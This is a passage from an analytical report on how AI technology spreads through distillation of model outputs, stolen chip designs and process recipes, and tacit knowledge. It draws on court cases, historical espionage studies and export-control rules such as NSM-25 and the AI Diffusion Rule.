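None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek had already given a partial answer in the longer version of its R1 paper, where it wrote that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added deliberately. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's statement is about pretraining, but most of the accusations concern post-training.

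In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In a separate reply to the advisory, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide. It also described American companies' geographical restrictions as unfair terms, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

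The ministry is right that the technique is the same on both sides, and both Anthropic and the American agencies call distillation legitimate in itself. The charge of double standards is weaker, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Kevin Wolf, a former American export official, gave the ministry's legal argument some support when he told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet isn't exporting it.

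### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Neither estimates how much of the progress comes from these abilities.

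The published counts are small compared with the data used in pretraining. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $22,500. Even if Anthropic missed nine-tenths of the traffic, and DeepSeek collected the same amount from each of three other American developers, the total cost would be under $1m.

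The agencies complain that DeepSeek's $5.6m figure is misleading because it omits "the true cost" of distilled data. The figure does omit that cost, but the price of buying the outputs was probably minor. Producing equally good data by itself could have cost DeepSeek far more. That saving is what matters here, but nobody outside the company knows how large it was.

A small share of the tokens can still have a large effect. If 1,000 examples can take a model more than halfway to R1 in competition mathematics, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter in post-training. But Hu's team taught a base model to reason using reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, so DeepSeek could have done the same for R1. A company could settle the question with an ablation, training the same model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results. Only the accused companies could run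 that test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish it.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to judge. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is evidence that text written by Claude got into K3's training data. It doesn't show how much text there was or how it got there, since web pages and public datasets also contain text that Claude wrote.

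The dates limit what Fable 5 in particular could have contributed to K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks with the model before it released K3. That is enough time to collect outputs and fine-tune on them, as MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests. But it is probably too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so K3 must already have had a strong base. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and had used more of them in Thailand, which could explain part of K3's strength. The researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

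On this evidence, unauthorised distillation probably happened on a large scale and probably saved the companies money and months of post-training work. The claim that it is the core of how they develop models needs much more support. Pretraining takes most of the compute in a final run, and the exchanges counted in published reports so far are far too few to replace it.

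## Chip designs

Recipes, weights and copied outputs let their recipient do more with a given amount of compute. A chip design makes the compute itself cheaper for every model its owner trains or runs. But it takes longer to put to use than the other artifacts, because somebody has to manufacture the chips first.

### From architecture to software

Engineers begin with the chip's architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits near them and how data moves between the two. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) handle many kinds of parallel calculation. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do a narrower range of tasks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, and the USCC notes that this can make them faster and more efficient for AI. An architecture fits in a set of documents, so an employee can copy it or remember the main ideas.

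The engineers then write a logic description, which is code that specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. They test it in simulation for months because they can't patch a mistake in a finished chip as they could in a program. A thief would want the tests as well as the code, because changing the design without them is risky.

Design software turns the logic description into a physical layout, the exact position of every transistor and wire. The layout has to follow the rules of one factory's process, such as how thin a wire may be. Another foundry therefore can't use a layout drawn for a TSMC process unchanged. A thief who can't use TSMC needs the logic description and has to pay for a new layout.

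The process recipe usually belongs to the foundry, not the company that designed the chip. It lists the steps by which the factory deposits, prints and etches layers on a wafer (a thin disc of silicon), with the settings for each machine. One of Samsung's memory-chip recipes has hundreds of steps, as Jacobs reports in *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China*. A copied recipe is useless without the machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. According to the USCC, only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and a factory can't convert its older machines to do the same job.

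Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the USCC that an extreme ultraviolet machine is hard to build even from stolen designs, and that keeping one running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. He thinks this experience is getting easier to steal because companies are writing more of it down for AI agents to use.

The manufacturer then packages the finished chip by enclosing it and connecting it to power and a circuit board. For AI chips, the manufacturer also places the chip beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Without memory that fast, the arithmetic units would spend much of their time waiting for data. A thief can copy packaging drawings, but bonding the parts together takes special equipment and practice.

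The last artifact is the software that programs the chip. It translates a model's calculations into instructions and divides the work among thousands of chips. Nvidia's version, CUDA, is the standard for training and running AI models. Copying such software costs nothing and requires no factory, but it generally works only with the chips it was written for.

| Artifact | What a thief can copy | What the thief still needs |
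|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nearly all of it, partly from memory | Engineers to write and test the logic |
| Logic description | All of it | A layout that fits an available factory |
| Physical layout | All of it | A factory with the same process |
| Process recipe | The steps and settings | Machines, materials and experienced staff |
| Packaging | The drawings | Bonding equipment, practice and a supply of HBM |
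| Software | All of it | Compatible chips |

### What a stolen design saves

Suppose a company spends $500m designing a chip, and each chip then costs $5,000 to manufacture and package. (The figures in this example are invented.) The design cost is the same however many chips the company makes, so a small producer pays far more of it per chip.

| Cost per chip | 1 million chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
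| Design | $500 | $10,000 |
| Manufacture and packaging | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total with its own design | $5,500 | $15,000 |
| Total with a stolen design | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reduction | 9% | 67% |

The theft saves $500m in both columns, but a foundry with capacity for only 50,000 chips a year can't make more by using a stolen design.

The $500m saving is also an upper limit, at least before counting time. If the small producer could buy comparable chips for $12,000 each, then without the stolen design it would buy 50,000 of them for $600m rather than design its own for $750m. Making them from the stolen design would cost $250m, so the theft would save $350m. If export controls stop the company from buying chips, its next best option is to design its own, and the saving goes back up to $500m. Controls on finished chips can therefore make stolen designs more valuable, provided that the thief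 can still get the chips manufactured.

If the only available factory uses a different process, the company that stole the design has to redo the layout. If the new layout and its checks cost $200m, the saving on design falls from $500m to $300m. The company also saves less time. If the design took its owner three years and adapting it takes one, the theft might save two years.

### Cheaper training runs

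The 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run from the earlier example cost about $13m on Nvidia's H800, at $2 an hour and 25% utilisation. A chip with twice the peak speed at the same hourly price would halve the cost to $6.7m. Every later run on the chip would also cost half as much, and any saving from better algorithms would multiply with this one. If a new training method also halved the number of operations, the run would cost $3.4m.

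Peak speed is only part of a chip's design. If the memory can't keep up with the faster chip and utilisation drops to 15%, the run costs $11.2m, a saving of just 17%. Better software and networking can save more without a new chip. Raising utilisation on the original H800s from 25% to 35% would cut the cost to $9.6m.

A new chip design helps companies only as they buy new chips, whereas they can apply a new algorithm to the chips they already own. The price per chip-hour also includes the chip seller's profit, which a company can avoid paying by designing its own chips. Google designed its chips partly to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

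### Linwei Ding and Google's chip files

That Reuters article is about Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and started copying its files three years later. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only pages containing trade secrets.

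The files described the architecture of Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems, and a custom network card. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Reuters mentions chip blueprints too, but there is no public sign that Ding had a complete layout ready for a foundry. He may not have needed one, because a company that buys its GPUs could use Google's methods of connecting and coordinating them to raise their utilisation.

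Ding seems to have planned something like that. In 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. Ding had uploaded the files by April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Chhabria wrote that even this later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former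 Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Federal guidelines base the range for theft largely on financial loss, so such a low range suggests that the court did not count a large loss. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

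The court record establishes the theft and an attempt to use it to raise money, but not that anyone built a chip or a supercomputer from the files. Zhisuan did develop a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but how much of it came from Google isn't public. On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and the venture firm MiraclePlus, which it accused of providing seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing.

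### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In the TSMC case, part of a process recipe went to a supplier of factory equipment. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including details of the equipment that etches 2-nanometre chips, according to Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC*, which cites the Taipei Times. ("2-nanometre" is the name of a generation of the process, not a measurement of the chip.) Investigators also found information about TSMC's older 14-nanometre process in the subsidiary's cloud storage.

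Tokyo Electron sells chip-making machines to TSMC. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), the court found that Chen photographed and copied the material to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids, and that he mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work. Knowing exactly what TSMC needs from an etching machine could save a supplier a lot of trial and error. A rival foundry would have got less from the same files, since etching settings are a small part of a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps.

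In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three former TSMC employees to between two and six years. It gave a former Tokyo Electron employee a suspended sentence and fined the subsidiary about $5m (Reuters' *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years*). On 30 July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected two appeals (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026)). The ruling finalized Chen's ten-year term and the six-year term of Chen Wei-chieh, one of the engineers who had passed on information (CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026)).

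The courts therefore treated the copying and the motive as proved. The benefit to Tokyo Electron is less clear. Kommersant reports that the information would have let the company improve its machines, but this doesn't show that it did. Tokyo Electron stresses that neither the court nor its own inquiry found that the company was involved as an organisation.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a separate case on 20 July 2026, alleging that a former TSMC deputy manager copied 21 confidential documents for China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

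### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

The best evidence that a stolen recipe led to a finished product comes from South Korea. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's leading maker of DRAM, a computer's working memory. DRAM matters for AI because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, so a company has to master ordinary DRAM before it can make HBM.

South Korean prosecutors say Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1bn) developing its first "10-nanometre-class" DRAM process, a label that in these cases includes the 18-nanometre process. They charged ten former employees with helping the Chinese chipmaker CXMT obtain it. They say one of them wrote out 12 pages about the process by hand to avoid setting off Samsung's monitoring systems. A South Korean court has described the stolen recipe as having 620 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's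 *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. If the 12 pages covered every step, each page held about 50, with little room for detail. CXMT presumably got the missing details from other documents or from the former Samsung engineers it had hired.

Courts have reached verdicts in at least two of the prosecutions:

- On 22 April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former Samsung researcher to seven years in prison. He had joined CXMT, which paid him about 2.9 billion won ($1.96m) over six years, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).
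- The next day the High Court sentenced a former Samsung employee surnamed Kim to more than six years and fined him 200 million won, in a case about 18-nanometre process data and equipment designs. South Korea's Supreme Court had thrown out an earlier six-year sentence and ordered a retrial. Kim and the prosecutors could both still appeal, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*.

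In 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce 10-nanometre-class DRAM, which prosecutors call "difficult to explain" without Samsung's technology. In 2024 CXMT started volume production of HBM2, an older generation of HBM, about two years earlier than outsiders had expected.

Timing alone wouldn't prove much, but former Samsung staff have since described the copying in court. An engineer surnamed Jeon testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research (TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026)). In September 2026, a former Samsung manager appealing a long sentence admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The manager had a reason to tell the court what it wanted to hear, since he was hoping for a shorter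 sentence, but his statement is direct testimony about use, which the Ding case never produced.

CXMT did not necessarily save the $1.1bn that Samsung spent, because it might have found a cheaper route or, with less experience, a more expensive one. CXMT still had to build and equip factories, and the six years of pay suggest that it needed the engineers for much longer than it takes to hand over a document.

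### Is a chip design a CTA?

Chip designs are probably not critical technical artifacts (CTAs) in the narrow sense, since an ordinary AI chip will run any model and NSM-25 lists "hardware advances" separately. A cheaper chip lowers the cost of using a model, but so does a better cooling system or a cheaper power station, and it is hard to believe Biden meant the term to cover those. A process recipe fits the definition even less, since a factory can use it to make chips that have nothing to do with AI.

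A chip layout with one model's weights permanently built into the circuits, however, would qualify as a CTA, because Biden named weights as CTAs and anyone with the layout could in principle read the weights from it. Software that divides one particular model across thousands of chips might also qualify, as code associated with the model. The software Ding took was apparently more general, so it fits better under "hardware advances" or "training techniques". The choice of category would have made little difference in a review of a foreign investment, because Biden asked CFIUS to consider all of these categories.

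## What the recipient must already have

South Korean prosecutors say the memory-chip maker CXMT obtained Samsung's process recipe, yet it still paid a former Samsung researcher for six years. CXMT evidently could not use the recipe without help.

One reason is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) compares it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but could not put into words. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, symbols or files, so a spy can copy it.

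Recipients differ in absorptive capacity, their ability to understand and apply outside knowledge, which depends on their own staff, equipment and earlier research. Suppose a stolen training recipe includes an instruction to go back to an earlier checkpoint if the loss jumps. A team that has watched many runs can often tell a jump that will fade from one that will ruin the model, while newcomers may throw away good work or spend weeks training a model that is already broken.

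### What a recipe leaves out

The recipient of a stolen recipe still needs chips. In the invented example from earlier, the rival has to pay $100m for the final run. Some methods help less at small scale, so a poorer recipient may gain less from the recipe. Unless the thief took the data too, the recipient also has to collect trillions of tokens, pay for any licensed material, and write or generate post-training examples.

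The recipient also needs infrastructure that keeps working for months. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 chips in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips, or one about every three hours. Software handled all but three of them without significant help from staff, and the chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

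Suppose a less practised team manages only 50%. It needs 1.8 times as many chip-hours, so the final run costs $180m instead of $100m. The recipe still saves $630m, since the team would waste the same chip-hours on the final run with or without it. But the total cost with the recipe rises from $370m to $450m, so a company with $400m can no longer afford the model.

The recipient also needs engineers, whose cost is the hardest to estimate. A model can stop improving during training because of a bug in the data, a faulty chip or a badly chosen setting, and engineers may have to work out which without guidance from the training recipe.

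### Transfer and imitation in other industries

Even a willing owner has to spend money to pass on a technology. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what it cost companies to move a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country to a plant in another. In his 26 projects, mostly in chemicals and oil refining, this cost averaged 19% of the project total and ranged from 2% to 59%. It tended to be lower if the company had transferred the same technology before. The recipients could ask the owner's engineers for help, which a thief can't do, so a thief probably has to do more of the work.

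Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied companies that got no such help, collecting data from firms on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted everything from applied research to building the factory and starting to sell the product. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long, according to Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*. Patents explain little of this, since they added less than 20% to the cost of imitating 23 of the 33 products for which they had estimates.

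The original 1981 paper also reported that in about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. The innovator in those cases usually had a technological edge, often in know-how, that the imitator had to build for itself.

Mansfield's 65% average does not apply directly to a stolen recipe. His imitators had no inside documents, so a thief should save more on research. But much of the imitators' spending went on factories and marketing, which no document would have reduced. The hypothetical AI rival pays 37% of the full cost once it has the recipe, far below 65%. This assumes its engineers are good enough to skip 80% of the experiments.

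Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, the economists who made "absorptive capacity" a standard term around 1990, argued that companies do their own research partly to gain the ability to use other people's. They combined a survey of research managers with spending data for roughly 1,700 business units of American manufacturers. Companies tended to spend more on research where the useful outside knowledge was harder to learn, for example because it came from basic science. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because Cohen and Levinthal inferred the capacity from spending rather than observing companies try to apply a particular idea.

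### East Germany's stolen technology

The best statistical study of espionage uses a database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service recorded what its informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without this espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. Productivity here means the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.

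The working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) explains the method. The database holds 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, each with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries, and found that industries that received more information relative to their size caught up faster over the next three years. As a test, they compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that had no access to the stolen material, and found no clear link between the espionage and those countries' productivity.

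The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper put West German productivity 189% above East Germany's in 1989 and estimated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without spying. Taken literally, those figures mean that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been only about 2% lower without spying, not 13.3%.

Most of the gain seems to have come from a small number of items. The intelligence service judged only 2.8% of the items it assessed to be "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The estimates by quality are probably noisy, though, because items it rated as low value also seemed to help, while the "valuable" ones did not.

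Glitz and Meyersson also split their observations into four groups by how far East Germany was behind West Germany. In the closest group, the estimated effect of a given inflow of information was 12 times as large as in the furthest, where they couldn't distinguish it from zero. They suggest that engineers in the closer industries were better able to apply what they received. That is a reasonable reading, but the closest group probably includes many observations from food, petroleum and utilities, where by their measure East Germany sometimes matched or beat West Germany. Something else about those industries might explain the result.

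Stealing technology may also have reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Part of this decline could be because companies can't easily patent stolen technology. But if they also did less research, they lost some of their ability to use information stolen later.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the Soviet Union still had to do most of the work of building its own.

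The Soviet team decided to copy the American design but still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the bomb, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His chemical engineers had to learn to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive, and others had to make the charges detonate almost simultaneously. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, although he had reason to emphasise his own team's contribution.

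Besides documents, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom wrote a manual from memory. Copying the bomb still took five years. Nobody in the team knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and the explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research. By 1952 there were more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

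Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested nuclear weapon design from China but took several years to master the implosion system. MacKenzie reports an American official's remark that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

The theft could have saved time even though the Soviet Union took as long as the Americans, because it might have taken longer still by itself. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, instead of 1949. A committee of the US Congress had concluded in 1951 that spies brought the Soviet programme forward by at least 18 months. Counting from late 1945, these estimates mean that espionage cut the time by roughly a quarter to two-fifths. That is close to the 30% that Mansfield's legal imitators saved, though probably by coincidence.

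Much of the Soviet team's saving must have come from knowing which approaches to leave out. Fuchs's papers, together with an official American report published in 1945, gave the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

The delays in nuclear programs are also weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than they seem. Every country in the comparison had to produce uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that a country also needs money, processing plants and institutions able to run a large construction project. A shortage of any of these would also cause delays.

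MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They were told that a new designer needs about five years to become useful, and that one designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook of the craft. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing can teach, but the minority who supported a ban didn't deny that those skills mattered.

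An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Livermore laboratory gave three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons access only to unclassified information, to see whether they "could produce a credible weapon design", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced one in about three years. But they didn't have to cast the explosives or handle plutonium, which is where the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble.

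### What carries over to AI

A weight file is much easier to use than Fuchs's diagram because it is the finished product. Its copies are identical, unlike two castings of the same explosive lens. After the Llama leak, hobbyists with ordinary programming skills had the smallest model working within weeks. Serving a very large model to millions of people takes more expertise, but a thief who only wants to run it for a few users doesn't need most of it.

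Code can be copied exactly, though it may not run well on different chips. A company can also rent a working data centre or download free software for training models. MacKenzie similarly notes that later nuclear weapons programmes could buy computers and equipment that earlier ones had to invent. Later AI developers can get nearly everything ready-made except the most advanced chips, which few factories can make and which export controls can put out of reach.

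Failed attempts also set an AI team back less, at least with small models. A bomb designer might get a few full tests a year, while an AI team can train dozens of small models in a week and learn from each one. This is probably why Hu's team needed only about two months to apply DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning recipe to a model with 32 billion weights. But final runs at the largest scale take months and cost too much to repeat for practice, so a team that has completed several has an advantage that small experiments can't fully replace.

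Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also treated skill in implementation as more important than simple ideas when John Collison interviewed him for *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025). Yet in March of the same year he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100m amount to a few lines of code. The two remarks are compatible if he had different recipients in mind. A few lines could save $100m for a company with an experienced team and a large cluster, but almost nothing for anyone else. Amodei is well informed, but his company benefits if people believe its staff are hard to replace.

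Hiring is the most direct way to get tacit knowledge. Anthropic began this way. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, where some of them had worked on GPT-3, and founded the company in 2021. They brought years of practice that Anthropic could use without stealing any documents.

None of the Los Alamos veterans who worked on the British bomb had worked on every part of the original project, and they had gaps in their practical knowledge, such as how to handle plutonium. A large AI company also divides its work, so someone hired from its data team may know little about keeping 16,000 chips running. A recipient may need several people from different teams.

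Legal hiring also limits what a theft is worth. If a company could get most of the recipe's benefit by recruiting five people for $50m, stealing the recipe saves it little more than $50m plus the value of any time gained. A company that can't recruit such people because of its location or sanctions would save more from theft, but it is also less likely to have staff who can use what it steals.

### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

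AI agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. They can write data filters, read error logs and adapt software to different chips, which a recipient would otherwise need engineers to do. At least one follower may already rely on them. The American agencies allege that MiniMax wrote some of its software with Claude Code, though they don't say how much work this saved.

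Agents may also make tacit knowledge easier to steal, because companies have to write it down for the agents to use. Lohn's point about chip-making experience could apply equally to large training runs. Meta went from restarting runs by hand to letting software handle nearly every failure, which shows that engineers can turn at least some of this skill into code that a thief can copy.

It's harder to say whether agents can replace the judgement of people who have managed the largest runs. Few public records describe those runs in detail, and each mistake is expensive. A good test would give a full recipe to two teams without such experience, let only one use agents, and compare the resulting models. Nobody seems to have published such a test at the scale of a leading model, so for now we can mostly only infer the effect.

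If agents do replace much of the staff, a stolen recipe could become less valuable to each recipient even as more recipients become able to use it. If agents halved every staff cost in the invented example, building the model would cost $850m from scratch and $295m with the recipe. The saving would drop from $630m to $555m, but a company with $300m, which couldn't have used the recipe before, now could.

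## How governments decide which artifacts to control

If AI agents let more companies use a stolen recipe, governments have more reason to keep the recipe from reaching those companies. Governments first have to decide which information to control. NSM-25 gave American officials a definition to apply case by case. The export control that followed in January 2025 instead relied on the amount of compute used to train a model. China, South Korea and Taiwan publish lists of technologies.

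### NSM-25's orders

NSM-25 defined CTAs as artifacts that would lower an outsider's cost of building powerful AI systems, and left officials to determine which artifacts met that definition. Biden gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain". Working with five government departments, ODNI also had to list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise those nodes.

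Biden didn't define "node", but he presumably meant a company, factory or data centre that many others depend on. ASML would qualify, because no other company makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A list of nodes would help counter-intelligence officers decide which companies to protect, but they would still have to work out which of a company's files would help a rival most.

Biden ordered the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give foreign actors access to training techniques, hardware advances, critical technical artifacts (CTAs) or similar secrets. The Committee can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the president, who can block it. Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy a tenth of an AI company and appoint a director to its board, who would see training plans and results. The Committee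 might approve the purchase on condition that the fund gives up the board seat and receives no technical information.

Judging each case separately works well for new kinds of artifact, since officials can ask how much the information would save the investor or anyone the investor might pass it to. But companies can't predict the answer, because NSM-25 set no figure for a substantial saving and two officials could reasonably disagree about the same recipe. CFIUS also reviews only information that changes hands through an investment, so it has no say when a rival hires engineers, steals a file or trains on a model's outputs.

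Very little is public about how agencies carried out these orders. The deadlines fell after Biden left office, with ODNI's on 22 April 2025 and the agencies' first progress reports due that July. Trump revoked the executive order behind NSM-25 on his first day but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. There doesn't seem to be a public list of critical nodes, and the agencies would probably have classified one.

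CFIUS's decisions are even harder to follow, because the law requires it to keep companies' filings confidential. Its annual reports count cases by industry and country, not by the kind of information at risk. In March 2025 Cerebras, an American AI chip designer, announced that CFIUS had cleared a minority investment by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Biden's order still applied, and a chip design is a "hardware advance", but outsiders can't tell whether the order affected the review.

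### A compute threshold for weights

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, a list entry called 4E091. Companies needed a licence to send covered weights to most of the world, although the rule exempted many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

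The entry covered a model's weights if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225m on H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, which is 17 times as much as the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP example. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

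The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense under the cost test, since a thief could download an equally good model for free.

A threshold is also practical to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute it used, so it can tell whether it needs a licence, and officials can check the developer's figure against its chips and electricity bills. But training compute only indirectly measures what a recipient would gain. If methods improve threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. The newer model's weights would be just as capable but fall far below the threshold.

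Distillation makes compute thresholds less reliable, because a student model's weights can stay under the threshold unless officials also count the compute used to train its teacher.

BIS never enforced the control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

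The removal also affects foreign investment. Some foreign investors must notify CFIUS before they buy into a company with "critical technologies", which American law defines largely by the export lists. If 4E091 were in force, the most advanced closed weights would probably fall into that category automatically.

### Controlling the compute instead

The November rule drops the limit on finished models but adds one on the compute used to make and run them. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that the limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, either in one data centre or across several linked ones.

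TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H800 working with 16-bit numbers, that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

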